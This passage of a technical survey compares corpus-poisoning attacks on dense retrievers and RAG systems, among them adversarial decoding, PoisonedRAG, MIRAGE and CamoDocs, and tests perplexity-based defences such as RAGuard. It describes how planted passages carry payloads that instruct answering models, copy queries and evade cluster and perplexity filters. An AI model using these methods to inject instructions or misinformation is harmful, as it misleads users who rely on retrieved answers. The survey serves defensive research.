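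The full method had a lower top-1 rate than the fluency-only version for all ten triggers, with gaps ranging from one percentage point for "Xbox" to 36 for "Netflix". The comparison with HotFlip varied more. The readable passage ranked first for 48% of Spotify queries and HotFlip's for 21%, but for Olympics queries the rates were 11% and 42%.

### Any-query passages

For the any-query attack, Zhang and colleagues grouped queries into 500 clusters, generated one passage for each, and tested the whole set on 1,000 queries:

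| Method | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0% | 1% | 6% |
| Fluency only | 7% | 25% | 58% |
| Fluency and readability | 2% | 8% | 30% |

HotFlip's failure here doesn't show that fluent text captures queries better. Zhong and colleagues captured most Natural Questions queries on the same retriever with a single HotFlip passage. Their attack benefited from unusually long vectors, an advantage that disappears with the normalised embeddings Zhang and colleagues describe. That difference may explain much of the gap, and the shorter passages may explain some of it.

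The drop from 25% to 8% is more informative, although it overstates the effect of readability. The readable passages came from a beam of width ten, and the fluency-only ones apparently from the default width of 50. The trigger test makes the same mismatched comparison with the same two language models. There, the top-10 rate fell from 73% with fluency only to 57% with the full method, a loss of about a fifth, compared with two thirds in the any-query test. Readability thus seems to reduce the attack's success much more when the queries have no shared subject.

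### Adding a payload

The 2026 version begins each passage with a fixed payload, a sentence that instructs the answering model to express a strong opinion about a brand. Adversarial decoding then generates a suffix of about 30 tokens that moves the embedding of the whole passage towards the target queries. Zhang and colleagues planted three passages for each of ten brands, one per cluster of queries. They tested each brand with 20 real MS MARCO queries that mention it, so the passages had to compete with legitimate text about the brand.

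The comparison method was BEAST, a 2024 beam search originally used for other attacks on language models. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to retrieval. BEAST also builds text from likely tokens, but it only keeps perplexity low and does not score readability.

| Retriever | Method | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Adversarial decoding | 18.4% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Contriever | BEAST | 24.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |
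| GTE-Qwen | Adversarial decoding | 7.0% | 23.5% | 41.0% |
| GTE-Qwen | BEAST | 7.0% | 24.0% | 41.0% |

GTE-Qwen is an embedding model derived from a large language model. On GTE, an embedding model trained on data that included MS MARCO, adversarial decoding had a top-ten rate of 36.0%, with no BEAST result for comparison. Getting a passage retrieved was harder than getting it to influence the answer. Once a passage was in the top five, answers from three models reflected the attacker's opinion in 66% to 88.5% of cases.

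For Netflix, part of the suffix from adversarial decoding reads "Netflix subscribers can browse through Netflix Original TV Series available through Netflix streaming", which is clumsy and repetitive but makes sense. BEAST's suffix for the same brand includes "Can Netflix Netflix be watched for Netflix prices?" A readability filter caught most of BEAST's passages and none of those from adversarial decoding.

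Requiring readability therefore reduced the attack's success at the top ten by about six points on Contriever and not at all on GTE-Qwen. The loss may be smaller than in 2024 partly because the payload is already a readable sentence and takes up a good part of the passage. Both methods keep it unchanged, so they differ only in the suffix. The cap on the readability score also makes the requirement easier to meet. Both methods probably used the same language model, since their suffixes for the same brand sometimes open with the same words. If so, a difference between models would no longer add to the loss.

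None of this explains why Contriever and GTE-Qwen differ. Contriever averages the vectors of a passage's tokens, so each repetition of "Netflix" may pull the average towards queries about Netflix. That would favour BEAST, which can repeat the name without having to make sense. Repetition may help less against a model that computes its embedding differently. No experiment has tested this explanation.

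*Perplexity Trap* (2025) suggests another way fluency could help the attacker. It finds that retrievers built on pretrained language models overrate passages with low perplexity, and traces this bias to a link between learning to predict missing words and learning to rank passages. This bias would help a fluent passage outrank gibberish. It is a weaker explanation for the result on GTE-Qwen, because BEAST's passages also have low perplexity.

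The gap may also still exist. With 200 queries, each rate has a margin of error of about seven points, so a real loss of a few points on GTE-Qwen could have gone unnoticed, and the six-point loss on Contriever could be partly chance. The Contriever rates of 18.4% and 60.8% are also hard to reconcile with a test set of 200 queries, which should give multiples of 0.5%. The March 2025 revision by Zhang and colleagues reports the same rates for a beam width of 30, but the 2026 version gives the width as ten.

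A small loss of similarity can still be decisive if a second attacker targets the same queries, though not if the attack competes only with legitimate passages. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) planted passages from two attacks in one collection and recorded which of them changed the system's answers. With three of four answering models, adversarial decoding changed more answers than the version of PoisonedRAG that needs no access to the retriever. Against GASLITE, it changed at most 0.15% of answers, while GASLITE changed between 79.5% and 89.8%.

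### Suffixes for existing misinformation

Zhang and colleagues also used the 2026 method to promote text that someone else had written. They took 20 articles from a collection of misinformation, had GPT-4o name each article's topic in two words, and had it write 20 queries about that topic. Ten queries guided the search for a suffix, and the other ten tested it. The table shows how often the retriever returned each article from MS MARCO before and after they added the suffix:

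| Retriever | Top 1, before and after | Top 10, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.5% → 23.5% | 8.5% → 39.0% |
| GTE | 12.0% → 27.0% | 18.0% → 42.5% |
| GTE-Qwen | 12.5% → 31.5% | 18.0% → 48.5% |

The two newer retrievers returned the articles more often than Contriever, both before and after the change, so Contriever's unusual weakness can't explain the attack's success. The gain at the top ten was 30.5 points on both Contriever and GTE-Qwen, and 24.5 on GTE. This is a realistic topic attack, since the attacker knows the subject but not the exact queries. However, the same model wrote the sample queries and the test queries, which may make them more alike than real users' queries. Zhang and colleagues didn't run BEAST or HotFlip on these articles, so the results show that a readable suffix works but not how much better an unreadable one would have done.

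### Moving embeddings and decoding them

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, start from a passage already in the collection and try to generate a text with different words but nearly the same embedding. They use no beam search or sample queries. The new text should then appear in the same search results as the original. It is meant to waste the reader's time, so it carries no payload and does not need to make sense.

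The attack uses two models. The first is a reconstruction model, which learns to turn the retriever's vectors for individual tokens back into the tokens themselves. On Natural Questions passages it recovered about 99% of tokens correctly. The second is a small network that the attacker trains afresh for each passage. It shifts the passage's token vectors so as to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{MSE}} - \min(L_{\text{CE}}, 5).$$

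The first term, $L_{\text{MSE}}$, is the squared distance between the shifted vectors and the originals, and minimizing it keeps them similar. The second, $L_{\text{CE}}$, grows as the reconstruction model becomes less likely to produce the original tokens, so the search raises it to change the words. Without the cap, the search could keep lowering the loss by making the original tokens ever less likely, even as the vectors became less similar to the originals. The cap of 5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.7% for an original token, and raising $L_{\text{CE}}$ beyond it does not lower the loss further.

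Because the vectors are continuous, the attack can adjust the whole passage at once instead of testing one token swap at a time. After the adjustment, the reconstruction model outputs the most likely token at each position. The retriever then embeds this new text, and the new embedding may be some distance from the shifted vectors that produced the text. The method also needs the retriever's internal token vectors, which is more access than adversarial decoding requires.

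Li and colleagues compared their attack with a fast version of HotFlip on the retriever SimLM. For up to 100 queries in each dataset, they took the passage that SimLM ranked first and built one adversarial passage from it. They measured perplexity with a small Llama model.

| Dataset | Top-ten rate, HotFlip | Top-ten rate, new attack | Perplexity, HotFlip | Perplexity, new attack | Seconds per passage, HotFlip | Seconds per passage, new attack |
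|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 19 (web) | 68.2% | 43.4% | 6,033 | 189 | 512 | 120 |
| TREC DL 20 (web) | 61.7% | 50.0% | 6,391 | 166 | 450 | 116 |
| Natural Questions | 77.3% | 49.0% | 8,022 | 231 | 588 | 128 |
| Quora (questions) | 52.7% | 32.0% | 59,469 | 462 | 137 | 97 |
| FiQA (finance) | 58.0% | 37.0% | 6,072 | 159 | 770 | 139 |
| Touché (arguments) | 44.9% | 42.2% | 14,038 | 522 | 231 | 102 |

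The new attack did slightly better than the other at reaching the top 50 on four of the six datasets, but worse at reaching the top ten on all six, by three to 28 points. Li and colleagues describe the two attacks as comparable in effectiveness, which is fair for the top 50 but not for the top ten. Their third measure counts an attack as successful if the adversarial passage outranks the lowest-ranked relevant one. On TREC DL 19, where a query has 95 relevant passages on average, even random noise met that standard 73.5% of the time, so the top-ten rate is the better guide.

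The attack's top-ten rates are lower, but it runs about four times as fast on average and reduces perplexity by a factor of 27 or more. Its objective does not include fluency. Li and colleagues attribute the low perplexity to the reconstruction model, which predicts each token from a vector that reflects the whole passage. The text still makes no sense. The attack turned a passage about earning interest on loans into one that includes the words "to to to money to taxes", which resembles the strings of common words in the regularised collisions of 2020.

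The attack's speed also makes it useful for defence. Li and colleagues generated 7,000 adversarial passages and trained SimLM to rank them below the real ones. The training reduced their attack's success rate by an average of 7.9% in relative terms and barely changed ordinary search quality.

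## Experiments with passages written or reworded by a language model

A language model can write a passage, or reword an existing one, in fluent prose without any search over tokens. Whether a retriever returns the passage depends mainly on how much the attacker knows about the queries.

### What the embedding must match

In one simple control, Ben-Tov and Sharif pasted a known query next to an unrelated payload, which was enough to reach the top ten for up to 96% of queries on the weakest retriever. In another, from the trigger-word test by Zhang and colleagues, sentences written by GPT-4o had a success rate of only 8%, although the prompt asked for the trigger six times in each sentence.

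The difference arises because the trigger test has no single query to copy. When there is one target query, copying it into the passage moves the passage's embedding much closer to the query's, even if the rest of the text is about something else. In the trigger test, the trigger was placed before ordinary search queries, so "Spotify" might precede a question about cooking. A sentence that only mentions Spotify matches one part of such a query, and it competes with genuine passages that answer the question.

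Adversarial decoding reached 64% in the same test with readable text, so effective readable passages do exist. GPT-4o wrote its sentences without seeing similarity scores, so the 8% measures unguided writing, not the limit of what a language model could produce. The test queries are also artificial. People who mention a brand in a real query usually want to know something about it, so a passage on that subject would be more likely to be retrieved.

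### Prose with the query in front

PoisonedRAG, the 2024 attack by Zou and colleagues, made copying the query into the passage a standard design. It uses a separate part of the passage to meet each of the two conditions, retrieval and generation. A language model writes a short text supporting the attacker's answer, and the attacker checks that a model given this text produces that answer. The attacker then puts the query in front of the text so that the passage is retrieved. The query is unlikely to distract the answering model, which has the same question in its prompt. This version needs no access to the retriever, while another version uses gradients to optimise the front part.

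Genuine passages rarely contain a user's question word for word, so a defender can look for this design by searching for the overlap. An attacker can respond by paraphrasing the query. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Across six defences that do not look for the query, PoisonedRAG's answer-manipulation rate averaged 49.9% with either the exact query or a paraphrase, so rewording did not weaken the attack on average. However, the attacker planted ten passages per question and the system retrieved only five, so a small loss of rank could have gone unnoticed.

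DEJA, the attack in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, also copies the query but plants only one passage for it. The attack aims to elicit a fluent answer that commits to nothing. The passage starts with the query, followed by a "hook" of prose dense with related vocabulary that leads into the payload, which presents the matter as disputed or uncertain. An auxiliary language model writes both the hook and the payload.

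Only the payload changes during the search. In each round, the answering model responds to the query using the draft passage, and a second model scores how useful the response is. The attacker's model then revises and combines the payloads whose responses scored closest to a chosen low value. Informative answers receive an extra penalty. These revisions do not use the retriever.

On Contriever and GTR-base, another dense retriever, the finished passages ranked in the top five for 94% to 100% of queries and first for 73% to 100%. With GTR-base, 80% to 98% of responses were vague in the intended way, depending on the dataset and answering model. The responses adopt no false claim, so these percentages are not answer-manipulation rates.

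On HotpotQA, the full attack produced vague responses 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.4% without the copied query and 73.1% with a single, unrevised payload draft. These percentages fit a test set of 78 queries, which would make the differences five and six queries. The hook may therefore have much of the same effect as the copied query, and the first draft much of the same effect as the evolved payload, but the test is too small to measure either loss well. Vague responses are also only an indirect sign of where the passage ranked.

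### Rewriting against a fact-checker's verdict

*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence about a claim and judge whether the evidence supports or refutes it. The attacker knows the claim and wants to reverse the verdict. This is harder than planting an answer when the system has little other evidence, because the collection usually contains good evidence for the correct verdict.

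The attacker first gathers genuine evidence, from a web search or from a language model's own knowledge, to imitate what the target system would retrieve. GPT-4o then writes a passage arguing for the opposite verdict. A stand-in fact-checker judges the claim using both the passage and the genuine evidence. If the verdict does not change, GPT-4o receives the result and rewrites the passage. In a sample of 100 general-knowledge claims, the attack succeeded on 41% with the first draft and on 65% within five rounds, at an average cost of 1.3 US cents per successful passage.

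This feedback concerns only the verdict. To help retrieval, Wu and colleagues put several rephrased search queries in front of the passage, and they also tested the passages without them. They measured recall, the share of planted passages that reached the top five, averaged over four datasets:

| Retriever (inner product) | With search queries | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 86% | 77% |
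| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 98% | 84% |
| BGE-large | 96% | 80% |

The right-hand column is the clearest evidence that an attacker who knows the exact subject does not need token-level search. These passages were written without guidance from a retriever and had no query placed in front, yet about four in five reached the top five. A passage that argues against a claim has to discuss the claim, and the embedding seems to depend more on the subject than on which side the passage takes. The main exception was a set of health claims on the original Contriever, where recall without the search queries was 47%. Wu and colleagues suggest that typing errors and informal phrasing made those claims harder to match.

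Reversing the verdict depended more on how many passages were planted. With ten passages retrieved and GPT-4o as the fact-checker, one ADMIT passage reversed 38% of verdicts on average over the four datasets, and five reversed 68%. PoisonedRAG's passages reversed 27% and 57%. ADMIT's average success rate of 86% appears to come from tests with five planted passages and only five retrieved, where high recall left the fact-checker with little genuine evidence, so it is a poor guide to how well one passage works among credible sources.

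### Questions the attacker has not seen

The attack in *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) does not require a known query. The attacker starts from a genuine document, such as a medical abstract, and wants to falsify answers about either one fact in it or the document as a whole. The open model gpt-oss-120b lists the document's factual claims and generates questions that six kinds of searcher might ask about them, from a novice who wants definitions to an analyst who wants exact figures. It then rewrites the document with the chosen facts altered and works some of the questions into the prose as clauses or asides.

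A series of revisions follows. Each draft $d$ receives the score

$$S(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,S_{\text{ret}}(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,S_{\text{mis}}(d).$$

The retrieval score $S_{\text{ret}}$ is the draft's average similarity to a sample of the invented questions, measured with a stand-in retriever. The misleading score $S_{\text{mis}}$ reflects how often a stand-in answering model adopts the false claim when given both the original and altered documents. Both scores range from 0 to 100. The writing model compares the best and worst drafts, explains why one scored higher, and turns the explanation into edits for the next round. Retriever feedback guides revisions of the whole text, whereas earlier attacks used it to choose single tokens.

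Chen and colleagues tested one planted document at a time, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever and GPT-4o mini writing the answers. They gave the same invented questions to two rival attacks, PoisonedRAG and the 2023 token search. PoisonedRAG put some of the questions in front of the altered document, and the token search was run against MIRAGE's stand-in retriever. The reported answer rates cover only the queries that retrieved the planted document. Each cell below gives the top-five rate first, then the answer rate over all queries, which is the reported answer rate multiplied by the retrieval rate.

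| Target and collection | MIRAGE | Questions in front | Token search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, BioASQ (biomedicine) | 75.7% / 59.3% | 69.6% / 39.2% | 66.0% / 24.8% |
| One fact, FinQA (finance) | 99.7% / 95.5% | 93.1% / 83.3% | 66.8% / 41.6% |
| One fact, TiEBe (news events) | 100% / 74.8% | 99.9% / 54.3% | 98.3% / 38.5% |
| Whole document, BioASQ | 40.2% / 18.8% | 32.2% / 8.5% | 48.9% / 7.3% |
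| Whole document, FinQA | 40.5% / 17.3% | 42.9% / 16.8% | 47.1% / 12.2% |
| Whole document, TiEBe | 89.7% / 15.7% | 92.5% / 11.8% | 92.6% / 10.7% |

For a single fact, the retriever returned MIRAGE's prose more often than the output of the token search. For whole documents, the token search's retrieval rate was three to nine points higher, although it changed fewer answers. This fits the decoding experiments, where readability reduced retrieval more as the queries became more varied. However, access to the target retriever might have helped the token search more, so the comparison may understate how much readability reduces retrieval.

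The attack passages also had few documents to outrank. BioASQ contains about 40,000 documents, TiEBe 3,100 and FinQA 2,100, compared with 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO. In a collection of 2,100, a document on roughly the right subject has a good chance of reaching the top five. Even the token search succeeded on a retriever it had not been built against. Zhong and colleagues had found that this almost never happened in larger collections.

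The attacker can also guess more about the queries than Chen and colleagues suggest. They withheld the real test question from the attacker, but that question is about the document the attacker started from. In the single-fact tests, the invented questions are ones that the correct answer would satisfy, so some of them probably resemble the real one. MIRAGE is therefore a topic attack on a very narrow subject, and it does not show that a language model can write a single passage that is retrieved for every query about a brand.

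An ablation on single facts in BioASQ separates the contribution of the writing from that of the feedback. Each row adds one component:

| Version | Top-five rate |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 47.2% |
| Explicit list of factual claims | 60.4% |
| Questions worked into the prose | 65.6% |
| Revision using the retrieval score | 74.2% |
| Questions from six kinds of searcher | 80.3% |
| Revision using the misleading score as well | 75.7% |

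Writing without retriever feedback was enough for about two thirds of queries. The last step lowered the retrieval rate by 4.6 points but raised the share of all answers changed from 49% to 59%, because the documents that reached the answering model changed its answer more often. Retrieving more documents did not weaken the completed attack, which changed between 58% and 60% of all answers with five, ten or 20 results. With more results, the planted document was present more often but influenced a smaller share of the answers when it was present.

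The choice of retriever mattered less than it had for gibberish passages. Documents revised against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, reached the top five for 75.1% of queries on bge-m3. Different retrievers learn to place a document near questions about its subject, even though they may embed an odd token sequence differently.

### CamoDocs: mixing genuine and false text

Planting several passages that begin with the same query also makes them easier to filter out, because their embeddings cluster around the query and some defences remove tight clusters. CamoDocs leaves out the query and tries to spread the passages' embeddings apart. It combines model-written text with token swaps, which are meant to hide the passages rather than improve their rank.

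For each known question, GPT-4o mini writes five drafts containing relevant, genuine information and five supporting a false answer. The attacker splits every draft in half and pairs each genuine half with a false one, which gives ten passages. The false halves stay as written. In the genuine halves, the search replaces tokens to increase

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert e_j - c\rVert,$$

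where $e_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th genuine half and $c$ is the average of all $n$ embeddings. A larger value means that the halves lie further apart. The attacker computes the embeddings with ANCE as a stand-in for the target's retriever.

At each step, the search picks a random position and uses the gradient to shortlist the tokens likely to increase the spread most. Because these are often rare words that do not fit the sentence, a coherence filter measures GPT-2's perplexity for the text with each candidate in place and keeps the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity. The search then computes the exact spread for each remaining candidate and inserts the one that gives the largest. After all the replacements, the attacker joins each edited half to its false partner.

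Nothing in this objective rewards similarity to the query, and spreading the passages works against it. Jung and colleagues prove that, for any set of passage embeddings with average $c$ and a query embedding $q$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \lVert e_j-q\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \lVert e_j-c\rVert^2 + \lVert c-q\rVert^2.$$

The left side is the passages' average squared distance from the query, and the first term on the right is their spread. This average cannot be smaller than the spread, so widely scattered passages cannot all be very close to the query. The attacker has to rely on the passages' subject matter to keep them close enough for retrieval.

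On HotpotQA, CamoDocs achieved average answer-manipulation rates of 61.8% with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 44.8% and 42.6% for PoisonedRAG. Each figure averages the results under seven defences. One of these searches for the copied query and stops nearly all of PoisonedRAG's passages, which pulls its average down. The advantage also disappears on other datasets. Averaging over three open models as well as the seven defences gives:

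| Questions | CamoDocs | CamoDocs with the query added | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.1% | 52.2% | 45.0% |
| Natural Questions | 33.2% | 46.2% | 44.1% |
| MS MARCO | 25.2% | 48.8% | 44.6% |

The effect of leaving out the query is easier to see when the only defence ignores wording. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and a filter removed the two most unusual embeddings among the five results, adding the query raised the rate from 76.1% to 78.2% on HotpotQA, from 44.3% to 74.3% on Natural Questions, and from 23.0% to 71.6% on MS MARCO.

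HotpotQA is probably a favourable case for the attacker because its questions are long and combine several facts. A passage written for such a question can cover all of them, while the genuine evidence is split across Wikipedia pages. MS MARCO queries are about a third as long, and many web passages may answer the same one, so a model-written passage on the right subject has no special advantage unless it also contains the query.

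These answer rates are hard to compare with those of single-passage attacks because they measure the combined effect of ten planted passages, not how highly one would rank. In a HotpotQA test with Llama-3.1-8B, CamoDocs passages filled 94% of the top-five places before any defence acted, so the answering model saw almost no genuine evidence. The attack also worked on retrievers it had not been built against, with average answer-manipulation rates of 60.8% on Contriever, 51.2% on a small Qwen3 embedding model and 41.0% on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002.

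Jung and colleagues tested the coherence filter separately, using Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA and TrustRAG, a defence that removes tight clusters:

| Components | Answer-manipulation rate |
|---|---|
| False drafts only | 8.7% |
| Genuine drafts added | 10.4% |
| Drafts split before pairing | 11.5% |
| Tokens replaced to spread the embeddings | 28.7% |
| Coherence filter added | 29.1% |

The filter reduced mean GPT-2 perplexity from 738.6 to 401.3 with no measurable effect on the attack's success rate, which changed by 0.4 points, or four questions in 1,000. The result provides little evidence about how fully readable text would affect the success rate, because the filtered passages are still far from ordinary prose. One describes "a well-affected musician who has had outstanding instrumental role on Snapchat County scene". Replacing the same number of tokens at random gave a lower perplexity,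 308.9, than the filtered search for tokens that spread the embeddings, but the success rate fell to 16.3%.

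## Tests of perplexity filters

Most of the attacks described so far produce passages with perplexities close to those of ordinary text, but a perplexity filter still catches some of these passages. How many it catches depends on the threshold, the language model that computes the scores, and the other texts in the collection.

### Setting the threshold

An operator usually scores a sample of real passages and sets the threshold at the highest score or at a chosen percentile. For a collection the size of MS MARCO, with 8.8 million passages, the choices compare as follows:

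| Threshold | Legitimate passages removed | Chance of losing at least one of ten legitimate results |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0 | 0% |
| 99th percentile | 88,000 | 10% |
| 95th percentile | 440,000 | 40% |

The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that the retrieved passages are typical of the collection. Losing one result in ten may do no harm, unless that result was the only one that answered the question.

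A threshold set at the maximum perplexity removes no legitimate text, but it depends on a single passage, which may be a garbled table or a list of part numbers. Scoring more passages can raise the threshold but never lower it, so the filter tends to be weaker on a large collection. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the maximum when they tested GASLITE. An earlier test of BEAST also used the highest score in a sample of real documents. In the 2026 version of their work, Zhang and colleagues switched from the maximum to the 99th percentile so that a few outliers could not set the threshold.

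Even a perplexity filter that catches every adversarial passage will flag mostly legitimate text. Suppose an attacker plants ten passages in MS MARCO, and the filter catches all ten by flagging everything above the 99th percentile of perplexity. It will flag about 88,000 passages in total. That is too many to review by hand, so the operator must either delete them all unread or treat high perplexity as only one reason for suspicion.

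### What the filters caught

*SilentRetrieval* tested a filter that flags passages with perplexity above 50, just over the 95th percentile for Natural Questions passages. The filter caught 94.2% of the passages from Joint-GCG, which has no fluency term, and 8.7% of those from *SilentRetrieval*'s own attack. Because slightly under 5% of legitimate passages also exceed the threshold, the filter flagged the fluent adversarial passages less than twice as often as legitimate ones.

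The attack was designed to pass this test, since the attack itself rejects any text with a perplexity above 50. The detection rate would have been zero if attacker and defender had computed perplexity identically. But the defender used a separate program, which could tokenize a passage or set its boundaries differently. The 8.7% detection rate therefore mostly reflects this difference in scoring, and an attacker could probably reduce it by aiming for a perplexity a little below 50.

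The 94.2% depends on how strict the threshold is. On MS MARCO, Joint-GCG's passages had a mean perplexity of 173, while Zhang and colleagues put the 99th percentile for real passages at 220. A filter that removed only 1% of real passages would let the average Joint-GCG passage through, even though its perplexity is almost six times that of the average real passage.

In their 2026 test, Zhang and colleagues computed perplexity with Qwen3-8B, which had not been used to write the passages, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, where about 1% of real text would be flagged. The filter caught 13.3% of the passages from adversarial decoding and 40.0% of those from BEAST, so neither method fully imitates ordinary prose by this measure. The percentages would fit a test of 30 passages, with four and twelve caught, and if the sample was that small, both rates are rough.

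BEAST builds its text from tokens that are likely under a language model, so 40% is surprisingly high. One possible reason is that Qwen3-8B gave those tokens lower probabilities than the model that proposed them. The passages are also short, and the first few tokens of any text are hard to predict because they have little context. These tokens raise the perplexity of a short passage more than that of a long one.

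### When planted text looks more normal than real text

A detection rate describes a filter at one threshold. Researchers use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to judge perplexity across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of adversarial passages caught against the share of legitimate passages removed at each one. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial passage has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen legitimate one.

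An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates adversarial passages from real ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A value below 0.5 means that the adversarial passages usually have lower perplexity than the real ones, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text does worse than removing passages at random.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* found all three situations with one attack, DEJA, in which a language model writes passages to elicit vague answers. The paper compared these passages with legitimate ones retrieved from the same collections. For each collection, it used Llama-2-7B to compute the perplexities of 236 to 275 adversarial passages and nearly 500 legitimate ones.

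| Collection | Mean perplexity, legitimate | Mean perplexity, DEJA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| FiQA (finance) | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

Comparing mean perplexities can be misleading. On HotpotQA, the means for adversarial and legitimate passages are almost equal, yet the adversarial passage has the higher perplexity in 76% of pairs. A few very improbable legitimate passages probably raise the legitimate mean, while most legitimate passages have lower perplexity than the typical adversarial one.

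The result for Natural Questions is close to chance because no single threshold can isolate DEJA's adversarial passages. Their scores form a narrow cluster, with a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with 101 for the legitimate passages. Slightly more than half of the legitimate passages score below this cluster, and the rest are spread out above it.

Wu and colleagues tested perplexity as a way to detect ADMIT, their attack on fact-checking systems. For each claim, they mixed one adversarial passage with the nine most relevant legitimate ones, giving 100 adversarial and 900 legitimate passages per dataset. The AUC was 0.23, meaning that the adversarial passage was more predictable than the legitimate one in 77% of pairs. They describe a filter that flagged over 60% of the legitimate passages and caught fewer than 20% of the adversarial ones, less than a third of what deleting 60% of all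 passages at random would be expected to catch.

Wu and colleagues name the tokenizer used in this test but not the language model that supplied the probabilities, so the exact value is hard to reproduce. The direction of the result is plausible because language models wrote both ADMIT's and DEJA's passages, and they tend to produce words to which other language models also assign high probability. People write less predictably, especially when they are informal or make typing errors.

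### What an average hides

A few very odd tokens have little effect on the average for a long text, which is why GASLITE's ten-token suffixes worked. Suppose 90 tokens of ordinary prose have an average log loss of 3.3 (the log loss of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability), and ten tokens of gibberish have an average log loss of 9. The prose alone has a perplexity of $e^{3.3}$, or about 27, and the gibberish alone has one of about 8,100. For the whole passage,

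$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{90 \times 3.3 + 10 \times 9}{100}\right) = e^{3.87} \approx 48.$$

This is just below the 95th percentile for Natural Questions. In a document of 1,000 tokens, the same ten tokens would raise perplexity only from 27 to 29.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) splits the planted text into a short trigger, whose only purpose is retrieval, followed by an instruction for the answering model. The search for the trigger starts with every token in the vocabulary equally likely at every position. It samples a batch of triggers, keeps those that bring the whole text closest to the known query, and makes their tokens more likely in the next batch. Triggers of as few as ten tokens achieved nearly 100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and eight embedding models. The objective does not reward fluency, so the trigger may be as improbable as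 the gibberish in earlier attacks, but it takes up only a small part of the text.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, measured dilution directly. Their attack has the opposite aim, to stop a document from being found, but it also adds ten optimised tokens, in this case to the end of an existing text. In one biology example, the added tokens are mostly fragments of computer code, after more than 7,000 characters of ordinary prose. The table shows how many altered documents had a higher perplexity than the 100th-highest score in the original collection:

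| Collection | Documents | Share of altered documents above the 100th-highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 50,220 | 7.3% |
| Psychology | 52,835 | 3.5% |
| Biology | 57,359 | 11.4% |
| Robotics | 61,961 | 2.7% |

None scored above the collection's maximum. The 100th-highest score is a lenient threshold because it removes only about 0.2% of legitimate documents. A cut at the 99th percentile would have caught more. The biology documents are the shortest on average, so less dilution may explain why more of them stood out.

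However, perplexity rose in every altered document, so a site that keeps earlier versions of its pages could compare perplexity before and after an edit, or score only the added words. Li and colleagues did not test either method, and neither would help against new passages.

Repeating a sentence also lowers a text's average log loss, and therefore its perplexity, because a language model can predict the later copies almost perfectly from the first. If a 20-token sentence has a log loss of 4 per token and four further copies have a log loss of 0.1 per token, perplexity falls from 55 for the sentence alone to 2.4 for the full text. A person would notice the repetition immediately, but a filter that flags only high perplexity would let the text through.

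### Scoring the parts separately

A defender can reduce dilution by scoring parts of a passage instead of the whole. If the ten odd tokens in the 100-token example are all at the end, the second half has a perplexity of 85 and the first half 27, compared with 48 for the whole passage. Both the higher score and the gap between the halves are warning signs. If the attacker spreads the odd tokens evenly, both halves score 48 and splitting the passage doesn't help.

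Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, built a defence called RAGuard on this idea. It retrieves 15 passages instead of the usual five, splits each in two, and computes the average log loss of each half, $f_1$ and $f_2$. From these it derives two scores:

$$\text{PD} = f_1 - f_2, \qquad \text{PM} = \max(f_1, f_2).$$

RAGuard computes the same scores for 1,000 random passages from the collection. It removes a retrieved passage if the difference PD falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of that sample, or if the maximum PM falls in the top 2.5%. It needs the maximum because a passage with two equally improbable halves would have a PD of zero. It also removes passages that are suspiciously similar to the query. The five highest-ranked passages that remain go to the answering model.

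Cheng and colleagues tested the defence against PoisonedRAG. They planted five passages for each of 100 questions per dataset and used GPT-2 to compute the log losses. Each cell gives the share of adversarial passages caught, then the share of legitimate passages removed.

| Filter | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 59.3% / 69.7% | 58.4% / 39.6% | 41.3% / 70.4% |
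| Two halves | 89.3% / 4.3% | 65.0% / 2.5% | 70.5% / 4.6% |
| Whole passage and query similarity | 81.0% / 13.3% | 57.6% / 13.5% | 73.6% / 16.9% |
| Two halves and query similarity (RAGuard) | 96.2% / 2.8% | 92.4% / 3.9% | 94.1% / 9.9% |

Splitting the passage seems to help a great deal. Without the similarity rule, the split filter removed far less legitimate text than the whole-passage filter, though it still missed 11% of adversarial passages on Natural Questions, 35% on MS MARCO and 30% on HotpotQA.

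The whole-passage filter is a weak baseline, though. On Natural Questions it removed 19.7% of legitimate passages with no attack and 69.7% under PoisonedRAG. Planting other passages cannot change the perplexity of a legitimate one, and changes in which passages are retrieved seem unlikely to explain such a large increase.

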